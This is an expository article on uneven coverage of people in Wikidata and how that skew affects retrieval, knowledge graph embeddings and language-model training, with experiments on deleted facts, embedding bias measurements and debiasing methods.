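Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software, launched a vector search service for Wikidata on 1 October 2025. Its launch statement, *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), presents the service as a way for developers to reduce false answers and cite their sources. Researchers have begun to use it. *Cost-Efficient RAG for Entity Matching with LLMs* (2026), for example, describes a system that finds records through the service and then fetches the statements connected to them.

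To build the database, a program writes each record as text, starting with its label, description and alternative names, followed by its statements. It splits long records into parts and repeats the label and description in each. A language model then converts each part into a vector. A person with a long record can therefore have several vectors, each of which might match a question, while a person with a short record may have only one.

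The database's main restriction is that it covers only entries with at least one Wikipedia article. Wikidata's project page, *Vector Database*, puts the number at about 30 million, based on a September 2024 copy of Wikidata. *Add Wikidata Vector Database to WMF infrastructure for easy access*, a more recent request on the developers' task tracker, Wikimedia Phabricator, gives about 23 million and mentions a newer version, built from a May 2026 copy and released that July. Wikidata had about 119 million entries when the service launched, so the database leaves out at least three quarters of them, though many of the omitted entries are not people.

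Limiting vectors to records with a Wikipedia article changes the mix of people in ways that are hard to predict. Wikipedia's editors decide who gets an article, so the database can leave out a record that has good sources. But the restriction could also narrow some gaps. If bulk imports added many Germans without a Wikipedia article, as Ma and Zhang's figures suggest, the database would leave out a larger share of the Germans than of the Vietnamese.

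The age of the copy affects which people the vector search can find, but not necessarily which facts the model receives. heise's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access* reports that the operators recommend finding the right records with vector search and then getting the facts from the graph itself. A statement added yesterday could therefore reach the model if the person already had a vector. Someone whose record was created after the copy has no vector until the next update.

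The service also covers few languages. It launched in English, French and Arabic, with Spanish and Mandarin planned by the end of 2025. Its code page, Wikimedia Deutschland's *WikidataSearch*, lists only English, French, Arabic and German. If a developer requests another language, such as Bengali, the service translates the question into English and searches all four sets of vectors. A person whose record has a label and description only in Bengali may have little useful text in any of them.

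The service also runs an ordinary keyword search across Wikidata, which can find records without vectors. It then merges the results with a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each record a score based on its position in every list where it appears:

score = sum of 1 / (60 + position in the list)

This favours records that appear in several lists. A record that comes first in the keyword results but has no vector scores 1/61, or 0.0164. One that comes 50th in both the keyword results and one set of vector results scores 2/110, or 0.0182, and ranks higher. Records that match in several languages score higher still. It is unclear whether the service keeps keyword results that have no vector, but even if it does, they start at a disadvantage. Developers can turn on a step that reorders the top results by relevance, which might correct some of this. The service returns at most 50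 results.

According to Wikidata's page, the service can "amplify underrepresented knowledge" because language models are biased towards facts that appear often in their training text, whereas Wikidata records each fact only once. This is an advantage for a little-known person with a full record and a Wikipedia article, but it does little for people without an article and nothing for those without a record.

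#### The Model Context Protocol server

Wikimedia Deutschland released a second tool in October 2025, and Saadé presented it at a Wikidata conference the following month (*Wikidata MCP*, 2025). The tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from Anthropic for connecting language models to outside tools. It lets a model search for records, read their statements and run queries in SPARQL, the language for searching Wikidata's graph. One aim is to stop models from inventing identifiers when they write these queries.

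For the microbiologist question, a model could look up the identifiers for "occupation" and "microbiologist" and then request every record that links them. This query covers people without a Wikipedia article, but it misses anyone whose record does not state the occupation. Vector search might still find such a person if they have an article and their short description includes the word "microbiologist". Because the two methods miss different people, a model that used both would find more microbiologists.

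According to Wikidata's *MCP*, the query tool returns only ten rows by default. A model that doesn't request more rows may present ten names as the complete list. The search tool also falls back to keywords when vector search is unavailable, according to the same documentation, so the same question could return different people on different days.

### What happens when researchers delete facts

The best evidence that gaps cause errors comes from experiments in which researchers delete facts from a graph and ask the same questions again.

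Much of this work follows the method of *Generate-on-Graph* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2024). Xu and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of two Freebase test sets, WebQSP and the harder CWQ. Many of the questions need a chain of facts. For example, to find the time zone of Apple's headquarters, a system needs to know that the headquarters are in Cupertino and that Cupertino is on Pacific Standard Time. The researchers deleted each necessary fact with a fixed probability between 20% and 80%. At 40%, a question that depends on two facts keeps both only 36% of the time.

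They tested several methods, including Think-on-Graph (ToG), in which a language model moves through the graph one link at a time. Using GPT-3.5, ToG's accuracy on CWQ fell from 47.2% with the complete graph to 37.9% when 40% of the necessary facts were deleted and 31.4% when 80% were. GPT-3.5 got 38.8% by reasoning step by step without a graph, so the graph no longer helped at 40% deletion.

Newer models lose less accuracy, but the pattern is similar. In *Explore-over-Graph*, El Khatib and Difallah (2026) repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They also tested their own method, XoG, which tries to recover missing links from patterns in the rest of the graph. The table shows the percentage of questions that each combination answered correctly.

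| Model and method | WebQSP, complete graph | WebQSP, 40% deleted | CWQ, complete graph | CWQ, 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with ToG | 86.2 | 78.6 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| GPT-5.5 with XoG | 87.3 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 75.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with ToG | 85.8 | 78.6 | 72.6 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with XoG | 89.2 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 68.8 |

Without a graph, GPT-5.5 answered 79.1% of the WebQSP questions and 74.0% of the CWQ questions. ToG therefore gave it no benefit on either set at 40% deletion. Claude Opus 4.8 got 80.7% and 62.8% on its own, so the damaged graph still helped it with the harder CWQ questions but slightly hurt it on the easier WebQSP ones. XoG did better than ToG in every case, though its lead with Claude Opus 4.8 on CWQ shrank from 5.0 points to 0.6.

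El Khatib and Difallah also used BRINK, a test based on Wikidata. Its designers deleted only facts that a system could work out from the remaining ones, so every question still had an answer. StructGPT, an older method, still dropped from an F1 score of 0.81 to 0.40 with GPT-3.5, while XoG dropped from 0.71 to 0.52. Methods trained specifically to answer questions from graphs lost less.

#### Which missing facts do the most damage

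*MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gaps. It used 1,050 questions, each with a small graph of relevant facts, and tested 13 systems before and after removing about 30% of those facts. The table gives the range of changes in F1, which is scored from 0 to 100.

| Facts removed | Change in F1 across the 13 systems |
|---|---|
| Facts at or next to the answer | 10.3 to 21.3 points lower |
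| Random facts | 1.9 to 12.1 points lower |
| The most common types of relation | from 11.2 points lower to 5.2 points higher |
| Facts about the subject of the question that don't involve the answer | from 4.2 points lower to 24.1 points higher |

Some systems did better after losing facts about the question's subject, probably because they had less irrelevant material to sort through. The number of statements in a record is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is. A scientist's record could have dozens of statements and still lack the one people ask about.

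Two further results from Wang and colleagues are relevant to groups with poor coverage. They averaged the scores of four language models that received the facts directly in their prompts. Removing facts near the answer lowered the average by 26.7 points on questions with small evidence graphs but by only 7.4 on those with large ones, perhaps because a large graph offers another way to reach the answer. The average also fell more on questions with several answers (30.2 points) than on those with one (14.4), which suggests that lists are especially vulnerable to missing facts.

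Part of the difference between small and large graphs may come from rounding. The test always removes a whole number of facts, so a graph with two facts loses one, or half its evidence. The four models were also small, at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models might be less affected. The loss for Qwen2.5 fell from 21.3 points in the 7-billion-parameter version to 17.0 in the 14-billion-parameter version.

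*Divide by Question, Conquer by Agent* (2025) also tested the effect of deletion, using a system that splits the graph into parts and searches only the relevant ones. Accuracy fell steadily as the researchers removed more of the paths that led to answers.

#### What this means for different groups

These experiments show that missing facts cause wrong answers, but none of them compared demographic groups. The researchers deleted facts without regard to whether they concerned women or men, or Nigerians or Britons. It is therefore an inference that systems give more wrong answers about groups with more missing facts, though a fairly safe one if the systems treat the groups alike in other ways.

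The size of the effect is much harder to infer. El Khatib and Difallah acknowledge that artificial deletion may not reflect real gaps, such as uneven coverage of different types of entity and of obscure ones. Random deletion removes scattered facts about many entities, while a person without a record is missing every fact. Random deletion also removes facts about well-known subjects, which the model may have learned in training. The model is less likely to have learned facts about people with little coverage anywhere, so these tests may understate the harm to them.

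How much a language model remembers from training may affect how well it copes with a graph that lacks facts. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tested Xu and colleagues' method, GoG, with a small language model. It answered 39.3% of the CWQ questions and 64.0% of the WebQSP questions at 40% deletion, but only 13.5% of a set that required recent facts, such as facts from 2025. The comparison is rough because the questions differed in other ways. Still, the model could not have learned many of those recent facts in training, just as it could not have learned many facts about a person its training text hardly mentions.

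In a simple, more direct experiment, researchers could choose women and men with equally full records, delete the same kinds of facts from both groups' records at the rates Wikidata lacks them for each group, and measure the difference in correct answers. They could then delete facts from both groups at the same rate and see whether the difference disappeared.

### Repairs during retrieval

#### Searching text as well

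The simplest fix is to search for documents when the graph lacks an answer. *Plan Then Retrieve* (2025) describes Graph-RFT, a system trained to decide when to search the web. Graph-RFT searched more often as researchers deleted more of the graph, and it beat the GoG method at every level of deletion.

A system like this has to recognise that the graph's evidence is inadequate. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, do this by checking whether one candidate clearly stands out. They convert the candidates' scores into probabilities *p* that add up to 1, and calculate the effective number of candidates:

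*N* = 1 / Σ*p*²

Two candidates with probabilities of 0.5 each give *N* = 2, while probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.22. If *N* is above a set threshold, the system retrieves text instead of building on an uncertain match. Ma and colleagues report that accuracy stayed stable when they added errors and gaps to the graphs. However, a language model had built those graphs from documents, and they were unlike Wikidata.

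This check detects ambiguity but can miss absence. If Earl S. Bell has no record and the pole vaulter is the only close match, *N* will be near 1 and the system may accept the wrong man with confidence. A better check would also compare details in the question, such as the person's profession, with those in the record. *Focusing on Context is NICE* (2022) takes a similar approach to linking, using the type of thing the text refers to, how well each candidate fits the context and whether the candidates fit together.

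Text search helps most when the facts are online but missing from the graph. It cannot help much when there are few sources about a person, and its results may be skewed towards the same people as the graph.

#### Letting the model fill the gaps

GoG has the language model write the missing facts, check them and add them to the evidence. In Xu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 and 40% deletion, GoG correctly answered 80.3% of the WebQSP questions, compared with 71.8% for ToG. But with GPT-3.5 and 80% deletion, GoG's advantage was less than one percentage point.

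The drawback is that nobody can tell where an added fact came from. Kang and colleagues could check the additions because they knew which facts had been deleted. At 40% deletion, only 2.6% of the facts GoG added on CWQ and 13.5% of those it added on WebQSP exactly matched a deleted fact. Correct additions were also hard to verify. Depending on the method and test set, 76% to 96% had no supporting passage in a collection of 6,040 Wikipedia articles. The search required a single passage that stated the fact, so combining passages or using other sources might have confirmed more.

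Kang and colleagues also found that most of the added facts made no difference to the answer, and that over 95% of GoG's correct answers did not depend on an unsupported addition. The system could often reach the answer through facts still in the graph, and in 30.5% of the correct answers on CWQ, the model seems to have supplied the answer directly from memory. A developer who looked only at accuracy could therefore think the graph was working well when the model was making up for its missing facts.

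That could hide a difference between groups. The model may fill the gaps correctly for famous people but with invented facts for others, and without sources a user cannot tell which has happened.

Kang and colleagues' method, TGComplete, adds a fact only if it finds text to support it. Its accuracy was not measurably different from GoG's, although 300 questions per test set were too few to rule out a difference of several points. Its additions were correct more often than GoG's, with 15.2% matching a deleted fact on CWQ and 21.4% on WebQSP. But between a quarter and a half of the facts it rejected were also correct. Requiring written support will probably exclude more true facts about people who appear in fewer sources, so this protection against invented facts could widen the gap between groups.

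#### Changing the ranking

A system can also reorder its results so that certain groups appear nearer the top. In the microbiologist example, it could easily include three or four women in a list of ten, since it has 175 to choose from. This would correct for a ranking that favours people with long records.

Reranking would not bring back the 325 women whom the search missed. To make women a third of a long list, the system could show all 175 women it found with 350 men, but it would have to leave out 370 other men who qualify. It would also need to know the gender of everyone on the list and what share of women to aim for. Setting that share requires choosing a comparison population, which is also a problem in measuring the skew. Reranking is therefore most useful for short lists of examples and least useful when the user wants everyone who qualifies.

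#### Saying that there is no record

The most cautious fix is to tell the user that the graph does not have the answer. A useful message would distinguish between a person with no record, a record without the needed statement, and a statement that the answer is "none". Wikidata editors can enter that last case explicitly, for example when someone had no children.

Such messages are an improvement because they replace wrong answers with missing ones, but questions about some groups would still be answered less often. In the invented example, a system that relied only on the graph could confirm the occupation of 72% of the men and 35% of the women. For lists, the system could report how many matches it found and how many it is showing. "Here are 10 of the 895 microbiologists listed in Wikidata, which is incomplete" would give the user a reason to keep looking.

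## How graph embeddings turn unequal counts into predictions

A retrieval system can return only the statements a graph already contains. Link prediction uses the vectors in a graph embedding to guess the missing ones, such as the occupation of someone whose record lists none.

Embeddings are a good place to study how skew passes from a knowledge graph into predictions. A program that learns embeddings from scratch learns only from the graph, so a skew in its predictions cannot come from books or web pages. Most of the research dates from 2019 to 2023, and much of it tests simple methods that are less accurate than newer ones based on language models. But with the simple methods, researchers can trace how unequal counts become unequal scores.

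### How a program learns the vectors

The best-known method, TransE, dates from 2013 and follows one rule: the vector of a statement's subject (the head) plus the vector of its relation should land near the vector of its object (the tail). The score is the distance between the two, with a minus sign, so likely statements score close to zero:

score = −‖*h* + *r* − *t*‖

Training starts with vectors of random numbers. The program takes a true statement, such as (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics), and makes corrupted copies by replacing the subject or object with a random entity, as in (Marie Curie, award received, Brazil). It then adjusts the vectors slightly so that the true statement scores higher than the corrupted ones, and repeats this for the whole graph. *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings* (Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues, 2019) used vectors of 200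 numbers and 1,000 corrupted copies of each true statement.

Entities with few statements get poorly fitted vectors. Each true statement about a person pulls their vector towards a particular position. Many more positions satisfy three statements than fifty, so the vector of a person with only three depends largely on its random starting point, and predictions about that person are close to guesswork. A person with no record has no vector. Poorly fitted vectors are probably more common for Vietnamese people than for Germans, whose Wikidata records Ma and Zhang found to be fuller.

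### A small example with bankers

Suppose each person's vector is a single number, with men at +1 and women at −1. The occupation "banker" has a point *c* on the same line, and a person at *p* gets the score −(*p* − *c*)². The graph has nine male bankers and one female banker.

If training used only the true statements, it would put *c* at the bankers' average position, (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. A new man with no listed occupation would then score −0.04 as a banker, and a new woman would score −3.24. With five bankers of each gender, *c* would be 0 and both would score −1.

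Corrupted statements reduce this gap. If 80% of the people in the graph are men, most of the random people whom the program falsely labels as bankers are men too, which pushes *c* back towards the women. When each true statement competes against many corrupted ones, as in Fisher and colleagues' training, the gap between the man's score and the woman's settles at the logarithm of a ratio:

gap = ln [(men per woman among bankers) / (men per woman in the graph)] = ln (9/4) = 0.81

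In this example, *c* ends up at about 0.2, so the man scores −0.64 and the woman −1.45. The gap depends on whether men make up a larger share of bankers than of other people in the graph, not just on whether most bankers are men.

If a graph omitted half the women in every profession, the gap in scores would not change. If it omitted a larger share of female bankers than of other women, the gap would grow. Adding thousands of male footballers would shrink the gap, because bankers would look less male by comparison. The formula is only a rough guide, because real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and people's positions shift during training.

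### What Fisher and colleagues found in Wikidata

Fisher and colleagues at Amazon Alexa published the first study of social bias in graph embeddings. They considered comparing the profession scores of one man and one woman, such as Barack and Michelle Obama. That comparison ranked "military commander" among the most female professions, although Wikidata had 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. Comparing Donald and Melania Trump gave a very different list. A single person's vector was too noisy to show what the embedding had learned about gender.

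They therefore kept the person the same and changed only the gender:

1. Take a person's vector and calculate how far the score for "male" exceeds the score for "female".
2. Move the vector a small step in the direction that increases this difference fastest.
3. Recalculate the person's score for every profession and record the change.
4. Average the changes over everyone in the graph.

Their version of TransE multiplies vectors (a dot product) instead of measuring distance. This makes the change the same for every person, and the calculation reduces to

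bias score = step size × (**male** − **female**) · **profession**

The score therefore measures how far a profession's vector points towards "male" and away from "female". Some of the Wikidata results were:

| Profession | Men in Wikidata | Women in Wikidata | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 6,664 | 280 | 0.121 towards men |
| Engineer | 27,333 | 1,124 | 0.103 towards men |
| Priest | 21,781 | 270 | 0.089 towards men |
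| Homekeeper | 1 | 322 | 0.120 towards women |
| Activist | 1,344 | 2,102 | 0.110 towards women |
| Nurse | 212 | 1,896 | 0.108 towards women |

The bias scores follow the counts only broadly. A larger share of priests than of bankers are men, yet "banker" has the higher score. Fisher and colleagues were also puzzled by "publisher", which the embedding associated more with Jewish people than with African Americans, although Wikidata had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. The small example suggests a reason. Publishers made up about 1.0% of the 1,588 people with Jewish ethnicity in Wikidata, but about 0.1% of the 16,280 with African American ethnicity. This difference in shares does not explain every case. "Restaurateur" also leaned towards Jewish people, although Wikidata had one Jewish restaurateur and 21 African American ones. That result may be noise.

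The study warned that a program using such scores to check new facts would be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician. It did not test such a program, and the bias scores have no natural unit, so they do not show how many errors the program would make.

### Whether the data or the model is to blame

Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data*, retrained models after changing the graph, using small subsets of Wikidata and DBpedia. The Wikidata subset had 4,905 men and 717 women. They added women from the full graph, concentrating on the five most common occupations, until the subset had 3,610 women. They trained TransE and another method, DistMult, on both versions and listed the 100 people each model scored as most likely to have each occupation. The table gives the percentage of women.

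| Occupation | Original data | TransE, original | Rebalanced data | TransE, rebalanced | DistMult, rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4 | 20.0 | 33.9 | 47.0 | 49.0 |
| Writer | 24.8 | 25.3 | 34.7 | 74.7 | 61.0 |
| Actor | 57.1 | 61.6 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| Footballer | 0.9 | 2.0 | 49.5 | 91.9 | 50.0 |
| Physicist | 1.8 | 2.0 | 26.5 | 44.0 | 58.0 |

Across the five occupations, women's share of TransE's predictions rose from 22.1% to 64.8%. Only the graph changed, and the models had no other source of data, so this is direct evidence that the graph's skew passed into the predictions.

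Radstok and colleagues conclude that the data causes the bias, but the method matters too. After training on the same statements, women were 91.9% of the footballers TransE predicted and 50.0% of those DistMult predicted. The researchers interpret the extra women as a sign that the models are less biased than the data, but when the data is evenly split, a list of footballers that is 92% women is no more accurate than one that is 92% men. They also suggest that random variation explains the excess, but that seems unlikely for the Wikidata subset, where both models predicted too many women in all five occupations. Another possible reason is that the researchers picked women whose statements connected well with the rest of the graph, which may have given those women unusually high scores.

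The gender ratio in an occupation also does not fully predict the gender association a model learns for it. In *Understanding Gender Bias in Knowledge Base Embeddings*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) switched a person's recorded gender, retrained the model and measured how the prediction errors changed. According to Kraft and Usbeck, "animator" leaned towards women even though most animators in the data were men. This could happen if the share of men was lower among animators than among other people in that graph.

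### Graph-only methods and language models

More recent link predictors use text as well as the graph. In *Model-Agnostic Bias Measurement in Link Prediction*, Schwertmann, Kannan Ravi and de Melo (2023) compared three graph-only methods with two versions of SimKGC, which fine-tunes the language model BERT on entities' names and descriptions. They trained all five on 3 million Wikidata statements about people, then tested how well the models predicted occupations. The test covered eight common occupations and an "other" category, with 871 statements about men and 149 about women.

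In the table, precision is the share of a model's predictions that were right, and recall is the share of people in an occupation whom the model correctly assigned to it. All figures are averages across the occupations.

| Method | Women's share of predictions | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 24% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 9% | 5% |
| DistMult | 26% | 4.3% | 4.7% | 10.9% | 10.8% |
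| RotatE | 34% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 8% | 5% |
| SimKGC | 21% | 49% | 45% | 32% | 41% |
| SimKGC, second version | 23% | 51% | 49% | 31% | 43% |

Schwertmann and colleagues conclude that the models with text are more biased because they show larger gaps between men and women. But the graph-only methods have small gaps mainly because they perform badly for everyone. SimKGC's largest accuracy gap is in recall, and it favours women. The test also included few women in some occupations (six lawyers, one footballer and no screenwriters), so a handful of people could have changed the averages.

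The comparison cannot show how much of SimKGC's skew comes from the graph. The skew could also have come from the text used to pretrain BERT or from the Wikipedia descriptions.

### Results across regions and methods

Bias measurements can change almost completely with the choice of method. In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) combined Wikidata records from 13 countries and regions into one graph of 22 million statements. They trained TransE and a method called ComplEx on it, then used Fisher and colleagues' technique to rank each region's occupations from most male to most female. To compare two lists, they divided the number of occupations in both lists by the number in at least one, so identical lists score 1.

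The two methods agreed hardly more than chance would predict on which occupations were most male or most female. For the United States, which had 1,886 occupations in the data, their lists of the 20 most male occupations had nothing in common, and neither did their lists of the 20 most female ones. Their lists of 80 overlapped by 0.01 and 0.05, while random lists of that length would overlap by 0.02. Kenya's overlaps were higher, at 0.70 for the 80 most male occupations and 0.63 for the 80 most female, but Kenya had only 100 occupations, and two random lists of 80 out of 100 would overlap by about 0.67.

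Rare occupations may be part of the reason. Das and colleagues included any occupation with at least one man and one woman, while Fisher and colleagues required at least 20 people. The vector for an occupation with only two people is poorly fitted, and a ranking of such vectors is mostly noise. This could explain why "charlatan" was among the most male occupations in ComplEx's lists. Whatever the cause, a list of biased occupations from a single embedding method is weak evidence about the graph.

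Das and Soni (2025), in *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, measured correct predictions instead. For each of 21 countries and regions, they hid the occupations of half the people, trained an embedding on the remaining data with each of four methods, and then trained a classifier to judge whether a person had a given occupation. The average gender gap was clear with GeKC, the newest method, where the classifier recognised 90% of men's true occupations and 81% of women's. The gap was small or absent with the other three: 90% and 86% with TransE, 84% and 83% with DistMult, and 85% for both with CompGCN.

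Das and Soni then labelled each occupation as favouring men, favouring women or neutral, and grouped the regions with similar totals. The groups roughly matched the division between richer and poorer countries, which Das and Soni call the Global North and Global South. However, regions with more occupations in Wikidata have larger totals, so the groups may partly reflect how much data each region has. Two of the four methods placed New Zealand in the mostly poorer group, which is easier to explain by its small number of records than by its economy.

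The paper also suggests that white-collar jobs lean towards men in the North and women in the South, while physical jobs show the opposite pattern. Yet with TransE, "businessperson", "physician" and "photographer" appear in the lists for both patterns. Many occupations probably had only a few people in the test data, so one or two errors could have changed their labels.

### Whether predictions feed back into the graph

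Link prediction could make a skew worse over time if developers added the predicted statements to the graph and then trained the next model on it. Suppose a graph lists 90 male bankers and 10 female ones, and also has records for another 90 men and 10 women who are bankers but whose occupation is missing. A model that recovers 80% of the men's missing statements and 40% of the women's would add 72 men and 4 women. Women's share of the listed bankers would fall from 10% to 8%, and the next model would be trained on the more skewed graph.

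The loop therefore requires a program that recovers a smaller share of one group's missing statements than of another's. Recovering equal shares would leave the 10% unchanged. Evidence that programs recover unequal shares in this way is mixed. Kraft and Usbeck report that Bourli and Pitoura found more bias in an embedding than in the graph's own frequencies. But for all five occupations, Radstok and colleagues' TransE model predicted slightly more women before rebalancing than the Wikidata subset contained, and SimKGC recovered a larger share of women's occupations than of men's.

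None of these studies added predictions to a graph and retrained on the result, so they do not show that the loop occurs. The older methods' low accuracy makes it less likely. At a precision of about 4%, a program would add more than 20 wrong occupations for every correct one, and editors would probably notice. SimKGC is right about half the time, so adding its predictions automatically is more tempting, but they are still far too unreliable to add without review.

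An automated error in a knowledge graph can reach the public before editors have resolved it. In June 2018, a Wikidata user's script wrongly recorded that the comic-book writer Stan Lee had died. Google's and Apple's assistants repeated the error a few days later, and Radstok and colleagues consider Wikidata the likely source. This was not an example of the loop, because the script copied data from Wikipedia and used no embedding.

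### Ways to correct the embeddings

#### Changing the training statements

Rebalancing works best when a larger graph contains real people to add. Radstok and colleagues first tried generating vectors for artificial women instead, using a technique called SMOTE, which creates new vectors between existing ones. This failed to balance the predictions, probably because the new vectors only strengthened the existing pattern.

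Du and colleagues added invented statements for occupations with more men, but the bias changed inconsistently across occupations. They had more success deleting the statements that contributed most to a bias, which also worked better than deleting statements at random. However, this removes some true facts from the training data.

#### Removing gender from the vectors

Bourli and Pitoura instead changed the finished vectors. They found the direction that separates "male" from "female" and subtracted that part from each occupation's vector:

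new vector = **o** − λ(**o** · **g**)**g**

Here **o** is the occupation's vector, **g** is the gender direction with a length of 1, and λ sets how much of the gender component to remove, with 1 removing all of it. Kraft and Usbeck report that removing more also made the model less accurate.

The measured bias falls to zero almost by definition, since Fisher and colleagues' score for TransE depends on the same direction. Other traces of gender can remain, such as a statement that someone attended a women's college, and a model can still use them.

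Adversarial training is meant to remove those traces as well. *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2020) describes two competing networks: a filter that alters each person's vector as little as possible, and a second network that predicts the person's gender from the result. The filter is trained to make those predictions fail. The method needs only the finished vectors, so developers can apply it to any embedding without retraining the embedding itself. According to Kraft and Usbeck, the accuracy of the gender predictions fell to nearly chance level, while a program that predicted occupations from the vectors stayed as accurate as before.

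Radstok and colleagues object that such vectors are neutral only relative to the network used to predict gender from them, and that a stronger network might still recover it. An adversarial method that Fisher and colleagues published in 2020 left some of the bias, probably because related information in the vectors still revealed gender.

#### Fairness-aware graph networks

Graph neural networks build each entity's vector from those of its neighbours, layer by layer. If "engineer" is linked to many people who are linked to "male", two layers are enough for information about gender to reach the vector for "engineer". Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2022) found in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* that networks with two or three layers predicted links better than those with one but had larger gender gaps.

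Fair-KGNN (also called Fair-RGNN) adds two terms to the training objective. One penalises any difference between an occupation's scores for "male" and "female". The other keeps the vectors for "male" and "female" apart, because training could otherwise remove the penalty by making them identical, losing the information that distinguishes them. Accuracy usually fell with the penalty alone, and adding the second term recovered most or all of the lost accuracy.

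The table gives results for two kinds of network, RGCN and CompGCN, with and without the correction. Accuracy is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position in the ranking, so a perfect score is 1. The gap is the average difference between groups in the rate of correct predictions about people. The groups are men and women in the first two datasets, and US and non-US players in the basketball data, where the models predicted salary bands.

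| Dataset and network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase subset, RGCN | 0.170 | 0.171 | 0.249 | 0.136 |
| Freebase subset, CompGCN | 0.222 | 0.224 | 0.063 | 0.031 |
| Pokec social network, RGCN | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Pokec social network, CompGCN | 0.217 | 0.211 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| NBA players, RGCN | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.404 | 0.122 |
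| NBA players, CompGCN | 0.349 | 0.346 | 0.258 | 0.229 |

The correction reduced accuracy by at most 3% of its original value, and in three cases accuracy rose slightly. The gap narrowed every time, by between about a tenth and nearly nine tenths. An earlier adversarial method that Chuang and colleagues also tested was the least accurate of the nine methods on the Freebase subset, at 0.135, but it was more accurate than TransE on the basketball data (0.276 against 0.208), so a correction's effect on accuracy depends heavily on the dataset.

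All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the existing graph. If the graph is missing many female engineers, correctly predicting them does not raise a model's score, so some of the drop in accuracy after a correction may not reflect worse predictions.

### Whether counts of real people can be equalised

Fisher and colleagues argue that "we cannot simply equalize the counts", because a graph records real people, and adding fictional female US presidents, for example, would make it inaccurate. They call instead for better ways to remove bias from the embeddings.

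Radstok and colleagues could balance their subset without inventing anyone, because the full graph had more than enough female footballers. Their approach works when a dataset leaves out real people, which is also the problem with coverage skew. Adding Earl S. Bell to Wikidata, for example, would make the record more accurate. But the approach is limited when there are few or no people to add. There has been no female US president, and many historical professions had few women.

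Kraft and Usbeck argue, using the example of US presidents, that an accurate record can still be a poor basis for prediction. They conclude that knowledge graphs may be suitable as sources of historical facts but not for inferring many of people's characteristics.

The objection conflates changing the historical record with changing how a model uses it. Developers can leave the record alone and still choose which statements to train on, how much weight to give each one, or whether to predict a person's occupation at all.

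## What happens when graph facts are added to language-model training

Unlike a graph embedding, which learns only from the graph, a language model has usually been trained on billions of words of text before anyone adds graph facts. A bias in its answers could therefore come from the text or the graph. Training the same model on a skewed graph and on a balanced one would isolate the effect of the graph's skew, but the closest existing experiments compare models trained with and without graph facts.

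### Training on text and a graph together

KEPLER and CoLAKE both start from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model trained to predict hidden words in ordinary text. They continue that training and add facts from Wikidata.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *KEPLER*, trained the model on text and statements at the same time:

1. Select 15% of the words in a passage from Wikipedia or a book, hide most of them, and have the model predict them.
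2. Take a statement, such as (Marie Curie, award received, Nobel Prize in Physics), and have the model read the opening sections of the Wikipedia articles on Curie and the prize. It turns each into a vector.
3. Score the statement by the TransE rule, and do the same for a corrupted copy.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the sum of its errors on the words and the statements.

The finished model has the same structure as RoBERTa and looks nothing up when it answers.

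The graph was a new dataset, Wikidata5M, with 4.6 million entities and 20.6 million statements. Wang, Gao and colleagues left out every entity that had no English Wikipedia page or had a description shorter than five words. This kept about 1.5 million of the roughly 5.5 million people then in Wikidata, so more than seven in ten were missing from the graph half of the training.

Sun, Shao and colleagues (2020), in *CoLAKE*, attached the statements to the text itself:

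1. Take a passage from English Wikipedia and use its links to identify the entities it mentions.
2. Replace each mention with a vector for that entity, and attach up to 15 randomly chosen statements that have the entity as their subject.
3. Select 15% of the words, entities and relations in the combined network, and hide most of them.
4. Train the model to predict the selected items from whatever they are connected to.

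For a sentence about Harry Potter, the model might have to predict the word "wand", his mother Lily Potter or the relation "enemy of". Half the time, the program drops the attached statements so that the model cannot rely on them alone to identify the entity.

With this method, a person's weight in training depends on links as well as statements. A person linked from hundreds of Wikipedia articles appears in hundreds of passages, while someone with a full record but no links appears only in statements about other people, for example as a spouse. The limit of 15 reduces the advantage of having a very long record, but not the advantage of being mentioned often.

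### Turning statements into sentences

Agarwal, Ge and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge Graph Based Synthetic Corpus Generation for Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model Pre-training*, rewrote Wikidata's statements as ordinary sentences, which developers can add to training text without changing the model. The result is the KELM corpus, with about 18 million sentences that cover 45 million statements. The researchers produced it in five steps:

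1. Match statements to sentences in the opening section of the subject's Wikipedia article. This gave about 8 million examples.
2. Train T5, a language model that converts one text into another, to write each sentence from its statements.
3. Train it briefly on a smaller, cleaner set, in which the sentences contain exactly the facts in the statements.
4. Group up to five statements about the same subject and have the model write a sentence from each group.
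5. Score how well the sentences match their statements, and discard the worst 1%.

The extra training in step 3 was necessary because the model had learned to invent missing details. Wikipedia biographies usually open with dates of birth and death and an occupation. When the researchers gave the model only the dates for Neff Maiava, a professional wrestler, it called him an "Albanian actor". Agarwal and colleagues report that step 3 reduced such errors, and human raters gave the final sentences an average of 4.36 out of 5 for accuracy of meaning. Any remaining inventions probably occur most often for people with few facts in the graph, so gaps in the graph could lead to false statements in the training text.

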